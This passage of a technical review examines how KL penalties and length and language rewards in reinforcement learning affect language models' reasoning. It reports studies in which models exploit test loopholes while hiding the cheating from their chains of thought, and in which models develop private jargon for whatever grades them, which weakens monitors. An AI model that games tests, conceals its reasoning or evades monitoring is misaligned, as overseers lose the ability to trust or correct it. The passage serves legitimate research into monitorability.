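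The researchers couldn't compute drift from human language, so they measured how well other models could follow the reasoning. They cut off each chain of thought at ten points, from 0 to 90 percent of its length. Three small instruction-tuned models then guessed the final answer from each fragment, without seeing the question. A guess counted as a success if it matched the trained model's answer, whether or not that answer was correct. In a second version, the guessers were the other four runs of the same model trained by the same method.

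| | Llama | Gemma | Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy after RLVR | 23% | 12% | 79% |
| Accuracy after supervised training | 32% | 24% | 63% |
| Legibility difference, best checkpoints | −0.24 | −0.17 | +0.02 |
| Legibility difference, similar accuracy | −0.28 | −0.18 | +0.01 |
| Legibility to sibling runs, best checkpoints | −0.17 | −0.09 | +0.56 |
| Legibility to sibling runs, similar accuracy | −0.15 | −0.14 | +0.39 |

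(The last four rows give the area under the curve of RLVR minus supervised legibility across the cutoff points. A negative number means that the RLVR reasoning was harder to follow.)

Llama and Gemma became less legible under RLVR than under supervised training, but Qwen did not. This fits the hypothesis, because Qwen had the least to learn. Before training, all three models tended to answer the question and then invent new ones, while the scoring program checked only the last answer. If either the first or the last answer counts, Qwen solved 61 percent of the problems before training, so about two thirds of its gain came from learning to stop after answering the question. The corresponding figures for Llama and Gemma were 8 and 3 percent.

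With only three models, though, Qwen could differ for some other reason. The comparison is also a little unfair to RLVR, because the supervised models learned to imitate GSM8K's own solutions, a style the guessers probably knew well. Sullivan and Koller don't report how legible the base models' reasoning was, so it isn't clear whether RLVR made Llama and Gemma less legible or supervised training made them more legible. The guessers also never saw the question, so a chain of thought scored well if it restated the facts and gave totals early, which is only part of being understandable.

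Sullivan and Koller infer from the sibling comparison that each RLVR run developed its own habits. If so, a model trained on the same data would be a poor monitor for its sibling. But the supervised runs had all imitated the same solutions, so they would probably follow each other more easily even if the RLVR runs had not developed habits of their own.

The model's answers depended on its oddly worded reasoning. When Sullivan and Koller swapped a chain of thought for one of similar length from another question, the probability of the model's original answer dropped by 0.59 to 0.69 on average in the Llama RLVR runs. The drift was also mild enough that a patient reader can work out what the solutions mean. In another example, the Llama model writes "2 - 25 = 23", and in a third it says three cities have 240 sheep before adding the third city's 20.

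### Illegible reasoning in larger models

Larger models have produced much stranger text. Sullivan and Koller quote reasoning that METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, found while testing GPT-5. It includes the lines "But forging above" and "Ear illusions." They also cite Jose (2025), who found that reasoning models sometimes produce illegible passages and do worse when those passages are removed.

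Part of Jose's evidence has not held up. *R1 CoT illegibility revisited*, a research note by the pseudonymous nostalgebraist, repeats the test of DeepSeek-R1 through a different hosting company. Both tests collected three answers to each of 100 hard science questions and used GPT-4o to grade how illegible the reasoning was.

| | Jose's data (hosted by Targon) | Repeat (hosted by Novita) |
|---|---|---|
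| Average illegibility score | 4.3 | 2.3 |
| Scores of 7 or more | 20.3% | 0% |
| Correct answers | 36.6% | 40.5% |
| Incorrect answers | 40.3% | 28.8% |

The weights should have been the same, so most of the gibberish apparently came from a faulty setup at the first host. On the questions where Jose's data was least legible, 78 percent of the original answers were wrong, compared with 48 percent in the repeat. Jose accepted that the paper's evidence didn't support some of its claims, but still thinks models may get some use out of text people can't follow. R1 is also a poor example of what happens without a KL penalty, because DeepSeek trained it with one.

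A better-documented change is in what words mean. In *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight*, Schoen and Nitishinskaya (2026) of OpenAI compared checkpoints from part of the reinforcement learning that produced o3. As training went on, the model used words such as "watchers", "scoreboard" and "aggregator" more often, and increasingly used them to mean whatever might be grading or monitoring it. Because these are ordinary English words, the researchers needed extensive manual review to notice the change, and a language detector would miss it. GPT-5 similarly uses "Redwood", the name of an AI safety organization, for almost anything to do with safety or testing.

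Some of this private vocabulary reaches users. Sullivan and Koller mention tools that translate the style of Anthropic's Claude models into plain English. They give the example "Merge is owner-gated; only owners can land", which means "Only owners can merge." The original is longer than the translation, so pressure to be brief can't fully explain the style. Belshaw (2026) relays a report that Anthropic saw Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 use invented jargon, odd punctuation and emojis during long training outputs, then return to normal language when addressing people. If this secondhand summary is right, checking only the final answer would miss the jargon.

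The causes are unclear. A commenter on *The unintelligibility is ours*, an essay about unusual chains of thought, argues that o3's "disclaim disclaim synergy customizing illusions" can't be an efficient code, because one wouldn't repeat a word. The commenter thinks o3's style drifted because nothing rewarded the model for writing like a person. Another comment compares o3's reasoning before safety training to private notes, so later training may have produced some of the worst passages.

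These reports show that large models' language can drift, and that the drift would often pass a language or format check. None of them compares a run that had a KL penalty with one that didn't, so they don't establish that a penalty would have stopped the drift.

### Length pressure and monitoring

Shorter reasoning might leave out information that a monitor needs. *Monitorability* is how well a monitor, usually another model, can predict something about a model's behavior, such as whether it cheated, from its chain of thought. OpenAI's paper *Monitoring Monitorability* lists length penalties among the reasons to expect monitorability to decline, because they encourage models to compress their reasoning.

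OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) gives some indirect support for this worry. Across 24 test environments, models that reasoned for longer were generally easier to monitor. But this comes from comparing a model's long and short reasoning, so it doesn't show what happens when training shortens reasoning. In the same work, monitorability rose early in two large reinforcement-learning runs and didn't fall materially afterward.

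The most direct test suggests the opposite. In *Side effects of length penalty in RL*, Luc Feron and a co-author trained Qwen3-4B and an 8-billion-parameter Nemotron model on mathematics, using Arora and Zanette's length penalty and a KL weight of 0.001. They then asked the models 5,000 multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favors a certain answer. When the hint changed a model's answer, they checked whether its reasoning openly relied on the hint.

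The models trained with a stronger length penalty admitted this more often, and the increase was roughly proportional to how much their reasoning had shrunk. Shorter answers were already more candid before training, but the researchers estimate that about 59 percent of the increase remained after they accounted for length.

Arora and Zanette had instead found that a length penalty made their own models' reasoning less faithful. They had searched for words such as "Stanford" and "professor", which also counts responses where the model mentions the professor and then writes that it will think for itself. When Feron and the co-author applied their stricter definition to Arora and Zanette's checkpoints, faithfulness rose there too. The rates also depended heavily on whether the hint came at the start, middle or end of the prompt, so the size of the effect is only a rough estimate.

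The length penalty did encourage shortcuts. The researchers gave Qwen3-4B a text of 2,500 tokens with one misspelled word and asked it to count the errors. The original model checked the text word by word and was right 94 percent of the time. The model trained with the length penalty was right 84 percent of the time, and in half of its failures it had checked whole paragraphs at once and found nothing. A monitor could still read this reasoning, but the model had done less of the checking.

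Xiong, Chen and Lakkaraju (2026), in *Monitorability as a Free Gift*, studied RLVR with only accuracy and format rewards. Their monitorability score was the share of hint-driven answers that a monitor caught, multiplied by the share of other answers that it correctly cleared. On average over two models, training on mathematics raised this score by 0.11 within the first 300 steps, then lowered it by 0.04 from that peak over the next 500. The early figure comes from the best checkpoint of the first 300 steps, so noise would exaggerate both the rise and the later fall. Training on instruction-following data, alone or mixed with other tasks, gave the largest early gains.

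In their experiments, allowing longer responses during training seemed to limit monitorability even when it improved performance. This agrees with the hint study but fits poorly with the worry about compression. But all these tests measure whether a reader can detect one particular fact. They would not show whether strong length pressure makes reasoning harder to follow line by line, and nobody seems to have tested that directly.

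### When the reasoning stops matching the answer

The one good comparison of runs with and without a KL penalty casts doubt on the penalty as a safeguard. In *Preliminary investigation: KL penalties in RL can increase CoT unfaithfulness*, Golechha, Black and Bloom (2026) of the UK AI Security Institute gave models very hard programming problems in an environment with known loopholes, described the loopholes and asked the models not to use them. They rewarded the models for passing the tests and for putting their reasoning in tags. The models solved under 2 percent of the problems honestly at first, and they learned to cheat.

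Without a KL penalty, Olmo-3-32b usually described its cheating in its reasoning. With a penalty weight of 0.02, it still cheated but mentioned this much less often. The difference appeared in all three random seeds. Qwen-2.5-32b often concealed its cheating even without the penalty, and did so nearly 100 percent of the time with it.

The researchers attribute this to the KL penalty. The reference model would almost never write about exploiting a loophole, so each sentence of such reasoning adds to the divergence. The cheating itself also adds to it, but earns a reward larger than the added penalty. If the model can cheat without reasoning about it first, it gets the highest total reward by writing innocent reasoning and then cheating. Consistent with this, the KL divergence of the reasoning tokens was much lower when the reasoning was unfaithful. But applying the penalty only to the code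 just roughly halved the problem, so the explanation is probably incomplete.

Adding a penalty of 0.5 for unfaithful reasoning, small compared with the reward of 4 for successful cheating, made the reasoning match the code again, which the KL penalty had failed to do. However, the same language model served as both judge and monitor, so the trained model might have learned to satisfy that judge in particular. Models with honest reasoning also showed more misaligned behavior on separate tests, perhaps because they had internalized cheating more deeply.

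The problem depends on the cheating being easy. METR's *June–August 2025 progress report* (2025) describes tests in which models received clues. When a model needed its chain of thought to use a clue, the reasoning almost always contained enough for an automated monitor to notice. But many loopholes don't need that much thought. Golechha and colleagues found that three commercial models could almost always identify the exploits in several public test sets without any reasoning.

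Earlier training also affects whether a model's reasoning matches its answer. *How Reasoning Evolves from Post-Training Data* describes models that learned chess through supervised training followed by reinforcement learning. When supervised training taught models to name the best move directly, reinforcement learning made them strong players but produced reasoning inconsistent with the moves they chose. Models that first trained on sequences of several moves played about as well, and their reasoning matched their moves.

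### Fewer different solutions

Researchers usually measure variety by *pass@k*, the chance that at least one of $k$ attempts is correct. Suppose model A solves each of two problems half the time, while model B always solves one and never the other. Both have a pass@1 of 50 percent, but with ten attempts A reaches 99.9 percent and B stays at 50. RLVR often raises pass@1 while pass@k stagnates or falls. Rewards for language, template or length don't counteract this, because a model that produces only one well-formatted solution still receives the full reward.

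Format rewards may even add to the loss of variety in a model's outputs. The survey *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) reports that training models to follow a format made their outputs less varied, although it improved their scores on benchmarks such as GSM8K, where structure matters.

The missing KL penalty doesn't fully explain the loss of variety either. *Uniform-Correct Policy Optimization* (2026), whose experiments use no KL term, attributes the loss to the reward objective itself. It also cites an analysis in which runs with the penalty amplify the starting model's preferences among correct answers. In *The Choice of Divergence*, Li, Zhou and colleagues (2025) compared training with the usual KL penalty and without one on mathematics and database queries, using Llama and Qwen models of 7 to 32 billion parameters. Pass@k fell below the base model's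 level in both cases, and the runs with the penalty did worse on tasks unlike the training data.

*All Work And No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy* (2026) gives a theoretical reason. Under any fixed KL penalty, the optimal policy uses the highest-reward strategy almost exclusively if its reward is far enough above the next best. When the penalty is weak, a slight difference is enough, as it was for the readable and garbled Korean solutions. If the reference model uses two strategies equally often and one earns 0.01 more reward, perhaps for being slightly shorter, the optimal policy at a KL weight of 0.001 uses the other only 0.005 percent of the time.

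To address this, Li and colleagues reverse the direction of the KL penalty, so it runs in the same direction as Sullivan and Koller's measure of drift. Before training, they collect the starting model's correct answers to questions it nearly always solves. During training, they penalize the policy for losing probability on those answers and apply no penalty on harder questions. This improved both pass@1 and pass@k over ordinary GRPO.

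In the two-strategy example, with a KL penalty of the same weight but in the reverse direction, the optimal model would use the lower-scoring strategy about 4.8 percent of the time, roughly a thousand times as often as with the original penalty. If it sampled 64 answers to a question, it would very probably use that strategy at least once.

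## How much a KL penalty restrains in practice, and runs that use both

Published runs use KL weights from 0.0001 to 0.05, and occasionally higher. The penalty may do almost nothing at the low end and can slow learning at the high end. Its effect also depends on how the training code estimates the divergence, which varies, and on whether the run keeps replacing the reference model, as some do.

### Experiments that vary the weight

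Several groups have trained the same model with different KL penalty weights. In *AGPO* (2026), researchers at the Chinese retailer JD trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with a variant of GRPO that learns mainly by making wrong answers less likely. *iGRPO* (2026) reports a similar comparison for a variant that adds self-feedback. In *A Comedy of Estimators* (2025), Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues tried much larger weights on competition mathematics, with Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Two other comparisons used models that process images, one for answering questions about satellite pictures (*Few-Shot Vision-Language Reasoning for Satellite Imagery via Verifiable Rewards*, 2025) and one for moving through a scene to reach a target viewpoint (*Where to Look*, 2026).

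| Study | Weights | Result |
|---|---|---|
| *AGPO* | 0, 0.0005, 0.001 | best at 0 on all five benchmarks, by 0.9 to 1.6 points over 0.001 |
| *iGRPO* | 0, 0.0001 and higher | best at 0.0001 (70.23%), with small differences |
| *Few-Shot Vision-Language Reasoning for Satellite Imagery via Verifiable Rewards* | 0.001, 0.04 | 0.001 better by 0.7 to 2.4 points on three measures, worse by 0.6 on the fourth |
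| Shah and colleagues | 0.05 to 1 | accuracy falls as the weight rises |
| *Where to Look* | 0.01, 0.05 | success falls from 24.8% before training to 9.4% and 15.0% |

A KL penalty with a weight between 0 and 0.001 hardly affects accuracy, while weights of 0.04 and above usually lower it. This may be why Mistral's researchers thought the penalty restrained too little, while Hu and colleagues found that it slowed learning. The viewpoint task is the exception, because the training itself did damage, which the stronger penalty reduced but did not prevent.

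The evidence on stability is mixed. The JD researchers saw performance decline noticeably when they trained without a penalty for hundreds of steps, though they still preferred a weight of zero. In the satellite experiment, the run with the stronger penalty, a weight of 0.04, was the unstable one. Its responses became very long and often nonsensical for about 200 steps, then returned to normal.

*Target Policy Optimization* (2026) reports that GRPO collapsed without a KL penalty when rewards were sparse and came only at the end of an output. The models were trained from scratch, and the penalty compared the policy with the version that had just generated the training samples. The result therefore supports limiting the size of each update, but it provides little evidence about the value of staying near a starting model.

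These comparisons score answers or task success, so equal accuracy at weights of 0 and 0.001 doesn't mean that the reasoning was equally readable. In *Why Summaries Turn Neutral*, Krasitskii, Gelbukh and colleagues (2026) trained summarizers with a learned reward in a sweep that did measure a property of the text, the variance in the summaries' sentiment. It fell from 0.210 before reinforcement learning to 0.184, 0.121 and 0.073 afterward at weights of 0.05, 0.1 and 0.2, respectively.

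The paper concludes that the KL penalty makes summaries neutral. This is hard to accept, because a stronger pull toward the reference model should bring the variance back toward 0.210. The paper also attributes about 82 percent of the suppression of emotional words to the penalty. In its table, however, 82 percent is the negative share of the penalty's own contribution, and the corresponding figures for the reward model and clipping are 58 and 75 percent. Something other than the intended pull toward the reference model probably contributed to the neutrality.

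The same training method can also produce quite different KL divergences depending on the model. Ghosh, Bhargava and colleagues (2026), in *GRPO Training Dynamics for Small Language Models*, trained three models on grade-school mathematics. The two larger models moved further from their references, with occasional spikes in divergence, while a 1.5-billion-parameter model distilled from R1 moved little and reached the highest accuracy. On science questions, that model's divergence stayed near zero, but its accuracy was the lowest of the three. A low KL divergence therefore doesn't indicate whether training went well.

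*GuirlVG* (2025), a paper on models that locate items on a computer screen, likewise reports that results depended heavily on the KL penalty's weight, $\beta$. Its developers got the best performance by multiplying $\beta$ by each response's reward divided by the maximum reward. They reasoned that high-reward responses carry the greatest risk of over-optimization. However, this scaling removes the KL penalty for responses that earn no reward.

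### Which changes the estimator penalizes

Let $u = \pi_\theta / \pi_{\text{ref}}$ be the ratio of a sampled token's probability under the policy to its probability under the reference model. The two common estimators of the KL divergence, K1 and K3, are

$$\text{K1} = \log u, \qquad \text{K3} = \frac{1}{u} - 1 + \log u$$

K1 and K3 both average to the true divergence over many samples from the policy, and K3 usually varies less. But training follows the gradient of the penalty, and an estimate that is correct on average can still have the wrong gradient. Shah and colleagues compared four setups, with K1 or K3 placed either in the reward or directly in the loss.

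In each case the penalty adds a term to the advantage of a sampled token. A negative term makes the token less likely. The table shows this term for two tokens, one that the policy has made 100 times as likely as under the reference model and one that it has made 100 times rarer. (For the reward placements, the term applies to the whole response.)

| Placement | Token 100 times as likely | Token 100 times rarer | Training by Shah and colleagues |
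|---|---|---|---|
| K1 in the reward | −4.6β | +4.6β | stable |
| K3 in the loss | −0.99β | +99β | stable |
| K1 in the loss | −β | −β | often unstable |
| K3 in the reward | −3.6β | −94β | partial or complete collapse |

Only K1 in the reward gives the correct gradient for the KL divergence of whole responses. K1 in the loss adds the same term to every token, which averages out to zero, so it adds noise without restraining the model. K3 in the reward makes suppressed tokens even rarer, which would explain the collapses.

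GRPO normally uses K3 in the loss, where the term against a newly favored token cannot exceed $\beta$ in size. With $\beta$ at 0.001, that term is tiny next to a typical advantage of around 1, however much the token's probability has risen. The term in favor of a suppressed token can become very large. **Standard GRPO therefore penalizes suppressing tokens the reference model favored more than it penalizes favoring new ones.** Shah and colleagues point out that the penalty's gradient is that of a KL divergence in the opposite direction, from reference to policy, computed token by token.

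The difference affects how well the penalty keeps out garbled text. Suppose the readable Korean solution from the earlier example is at first 100 times as likely as the garbled one, and a single token determines which one the model writes. Suppose also that the garbled solution earns 0.001 more reward and that $\beta$ is 0.001. With K1 in the reward, the best policy writes the garbled solution 2.6 percent of the time. With K3 in the loss, it writes it 10 percent of the time. If the two solutions earn the same reward, the odds stay at 100 to 1 with either method.

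DeepSeek corrected this in a later model. *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) reports that the old K3 gradient gave huge weights to tokens that had become much rarer, and that the resulting noisy updates reduced the quality of later samples. DeepSeek now multiplies K3 by the ratio of the token's current probability to its probability when it was sampled. If the samples are fresh, the terms in the table become −4.6β and +4.6β again, though for each token separately. DeepSeek made the change for stability, but it also means that a given β pushes harder against new habits than it did in R1.

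Shah and colleagues also got better models with K1 in the reward than with K3 in the loss. At a weight of 0.05, Qwen2.5-7B scored 6 percent higher in relative terms on mathematics and 19 percent higher on college science questions, which it hadn't trained on. Llama gained 16 percent on mathematics and 4 percent on science. They attribute the gains to the correct gradient that K1 gives in the reward. But a penalty of the same weight restrains the model by different amounts in the reward and in the loss, so some of the gain may come from that difference.

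Noise in the KL estimate matters even when the gradient is correct. *Better Estimation of the Kullback–Leibler Divergence Between Language Models* (2025) describes an estimator that uses the model's whole next-token distribution at each position instead of only the sampled token. In experiments that trained a model to write positive movie reviews, with five runs per estimator, only this one combined a low divergence with a high reward in every run.

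### Replacing the reference model

Suppose that at some point in an English solution the reference model writes a Chinese word 1 percent of the time, and that the penalty lets the odds of a Chinese word grow by at most half. With a fixed reference, the share of Chinese can't rise above 1.5 percent. If training code replaces the reference with the latest policy every 400 steps, the odds can grow by half again in each stretch:

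| Stretches completed | Share of Chinese | KL from latest reference (nats) | KL from original reference (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.5% | 0.001 | 0.001 |
| 5 | 7.1% | 0.005 | 0.08 |
| 10 | 37% | 0.018 | 1.0 |
| 15 | 82% | 0.013 | 3.3 |
| 26 | 99.7% | 0.0002 | 4.6 |

The divergence the penalty measures never rises much above 0.02 nats, while the true distance from the original model grows to 4.6 nats. By the last stretch, the penalty would even penalize a return to English. R1-Zero had 26 such stretches, although its language mixing may not have followed this path.

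Replacing the reference model is still useful in long runs. *Scaling Up RL* (2025), a report from NVIDIA, describes eight consecutive runs on one 1.5-billion-parameter model, which together took about 16,000 GPU-hours. They covered mathematics, code, science, logic puzzles and, from the third run, instruction following. The KL penalty's weight was only 0.0001. When validation scores fell or stopped improving, NVIDIA's researchers replaced the reference model and reset the optimizer's internal state. When they extended the first run without doing this, the model's score on a coding benchmark dropped sharply. After a reset, scores improved again.

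*Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* describes the same idea in ProRL, a method by some of the same researchers. According to the paper, training stalls after a few hundred steps because the accumulated divergence from a fixed reference comes to dominate the objective.

Using K3 in the loss may be one reason a weight as small as 0.0001 could dominate. When a sampled token has become 10,000 times rarer than under the reference, its weighted KL term is about +1, as large as a typical advantage. Resetting the reference removes that term. Some of the recovery may also come from resetting the optimizer, which NVIDIA's researchers always did at the same time.

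They also compared ordinary GRPO with and without the penalty. Without it, the model's outputs quickly became less varied, which left it fewer alternatives to learn from. The small penalty slowed this, as did DAPO's higher clipping limit, and the final recipe used both. The finished model scored 14.7 percent higher than the starting model in mathematics and 13.9 percent higher in coding. Because the recipe changed many things at once, it is unclear how much of this gain came from the penalty.

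NVIDIA's researchers argue that the case for dropping the KL penalty applies mostly to base models. Their model had already learned from R1 to write coherent chains of thought, so the penalty had something worth preserving. This distinction is sensible and fits R1-Zero, which started from a base model. Even with the KL penalty, though, responses suddenly became longer in the third run because the model repeated its answer and failed to stop. The researchers fixed this by adding a targeted reward that penalized responses that didn't end properly.

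### Outdated samples and unreliable rewards

Large training systems often generate outputs and update the policy at the same time. The outputs then come from a slightly older policy, and learning from them can be unstable. Shah and colleagues tested this on a number puzzle called Countdown, with outputs of three different ages. Training was unstable without a KL penalty. A penalty with a weight of 0.005 stabilized it, using either K1 in the reward or K3 in the loss.

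But outdated samples don't always require a KL penalty. Mistral also trained asynchronously and didn't use one. *Magistral* says the system sent new weights to the generating machines even mid-answer, so the latest tokens always came from a recent policy. To handle outdated samples in *DeepSeek-V3.2*, DeepSeek's researchers leave an output out of the update if it has a negative advantage and its probability has fallen too far since sampling. This also uses a KL estimate, but it compares the policy with the one that generated the output, not with the reference model.

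The argument for a penalty is different when a learned model supplies the reward. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) cites earlier work with human feedback in which true quality rose and then fell as the model diverged further from the reference model. The best penalty weight depends heavily on how reliable the feedback is. With noisy feedback, a penalty strong enough to prevent over-optimization may also stop the model from correcting mistakes it learned in supervised training.

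A length penalty doesn't remove the need for other protection here. *Reward Bias Substitution* also reports on adding one to a method that trains directly on people's preferences between pairs of answers. Outputs became shorter, but in 11 of 12 settings length still explained 19 to 37 percent of the variation in the reward the model had implicitly learned.

A KL penalty is imprecise even for this purpose. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) describes training a 1-billion-parameter model to summarize Reddit posts with several KL weights. Higher weights kept the policy closer to the reference model but also reduced exploration. A method that suppressed updates only where the reward model seemed unreliable reached a higher peak true reward. Its developers argue that a KL penalty controls how far the policy moves but treats all directions alike. This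 argument could also support using a language reward, which acts on a single direction.

### A reference model that prefers the wrong language

Besides using memory and computation, a KL penalty can work against a targeted reward. The smaller of the M-Thinker models originally answered only 0.25 percent of Korean questions in Korean. Suppose its training had included a bonus of 0.1 for answering in Korean and a KL penalty measured against the original model, and that it were equally accurate whether or not it answered in Korean. The best policy would then answer in Korean about 3 percent of the time with a KL weight of 0.04, and practically always with a weight of 0.001.

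A KL weight of 0.001 therefore does little to stop training from changing the language a model reasons in, at least once training has run to completion. It also does little to prevent a switch to English when switching raises the correctness reward. A KL penalty helps with language only if the reference model already has the right language habits and the weight is high enough to preserve them. The supervised Greek model would have been a good reference. The model it was trained from never reasoned wholly in Greek, so a strong penalty for moving away from that model would have made it harder to train reasoning in Greek.

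### Staying close without a penalty

Even without a KL penalty, reinforcement learning tends to favor solutions close to the starting model, a tendency that Shenfeld and colleagues call RL's Razor. This happens because the policy learns from its own samples. Each update reweights outputs that the model already produces fairly often, whereas supervised fine-tuning can train it on text that it would almost never write.

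The researchers trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on mathematics, science questions or tool use, and a robot-control model on picking up a can. Some models learned by GRPO with a right-or-wrong reward and no KL penalty, and others by supervised fine-tuning. The researchers trained dozens of models with different settings so that they could compare the two methods at equal performance on the new task. To see what the language models had retained, they tested them on six unrelated benchmarks, which included general knowledge, instruction following and coding. These scores stayed nearly unchanged as models learned the new task with GRPO, but fell with supervised fine-tuning. They fell most sharply in the mathematics experiment, where even small gains in mathematics came with large losses on the benchmarks.

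The researchers then looked for a quantity that predicts forgetting. In a toy task, they trained a small network to tell odd handwritten digits from even ones and measured how much it forgot about classifying pictures of clothing. The KL divergence from the starting model to the trained one, measured on the new task, explained 96 percent of the variation in forgetting. The divergence in the usual direction explained 93 percent, and measures of how much the weights had changed explained 34 to 58 percent. Lambert quotes the 96 percent figure, but KL divergence explained only 71 percent of the variation in the language models.

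For a more direct test on the toy task, the researchers worked out which set of correct labels was closest to the starting model and used it for supervised training. This network forgot even less than the one trained by reinforcement learning. This suggests that staying close to the starting model reduces forgetting, whether through reinforcement learning or another method.

Shenfeld and colleagues attribute reinforcement learning's lower forgetting to learning from the model's own samples. Other researchers had suggested that it forgets less because it also learns from wrong answers, but a model trained only on its own correct answers retained old skills about as well as one trained with GRPO. A model trained using wrong answers written by another model forgot about as much as one trained with supervised fine-tuning. Lambert places the result beside other work that gives the same explanation.

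Magistral, which Mistral trained on text alone and without a KL penalty, fits this pattern. According to *Magistral*, the model's ability to understand images, follow instructions and call external functions stayed the same or improved. This is good evidence that training without a penalty needn't destroy other abilities. But the result doesn't come from a comparison with a penalised run, and tests of these abilities wouldn't reveal a gradual change in how the model writes its reasoning.

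Shenfeld and colleagues acknowledge that they don't know why a larger divergence on a new task disrupts old skills, that they studied only models of moderate size, and that they didn't test training on outdated samples. They also rewarded only success, so their results don't show whether a language or length reward would cause more forgetting by moving the model further.

Sullivan and Koller raise a more basic objection. On the new tasks where they expect language drift, which they liken to forgetting how to write like a person, even the successful policy closest to the starting model may be far from it.

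### Recipes that use both

DeepSeek-V3.2 combines more of these tools than any other recipe discussed here. DeepSeek trained the model on reasoning, agent tasks and human preferences in a single stage, to avoid the forgetting that training on them one after another can cause. According to *DeepSeek-V3.2*, reasoning and agent tasks used a rule-based outcome reward, a length penalty and a language-consistency reward. For general tasks, a language model graded each answer against criteria written for that prompt.

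DeepSeek's researchers varied the strength of the KL penalty by domain and found that mathematics, for example, could do better with a weak penalty or none. This matches the idea that a penalty is least useful where a program can check the answer, although they don't give that reason. They also don't divide advantages by the standard deviation, so a small language bonus stays small.

Another part of the recipe limits language mixing without a reward. DeepSeek used top-p sampling, the same restriction to the most probable tokens that kept Llama's reasoning mostly in Ukrainian. DeepSeek also ignored the excluded tokens when it computed the policy's probabilities during training, and reports that this combination kept the language consistent. Since DeepSeek-V3.2 also had a language reward, we can't tell from its consistency whether the reward or this combination contributed more.

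*AutoRule* (2025), which trains models on human preferences, combines a KL penalty with a simpler length term. It subtracts

$$\frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{|y|}{300}\right) - \frac{1}{2}$$

from the reward. A response of 300 tokens loses nothing, one of 600 loses 0.5, and one of 150 gains 0.25. The developers call 300 the target length, but the reward keeps rising as responses get shorter, so the KL penalty and the main reward have to keep them from becoming too short.

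Some 2026 papers set the KL penalty differently for different experiments. *iGRPO* and *AGPO* settle on no penalty for mathematics, while *Target Policy Optimization* uses a weight of 0.001 when it trains language models on GSM8K. The papers make these choices for accuracy and convenience, and none of them tests how well the penalty keeps reasoning readable or in one language.

None of the experiments discussed here compares a KL penalty with targeted rewards at the same accuracy. DeepSeek's test of its language reward varied only that reward. The closest comparison is the cheating experiment by Golechha and colleagues, where a direct penalty for unfaithful reasoning corrected a problem that the KL penalty had made worse. But they added the direct penalty to runs that already had the KL penalty, and measured honesty about cheating rather than language, format or length.
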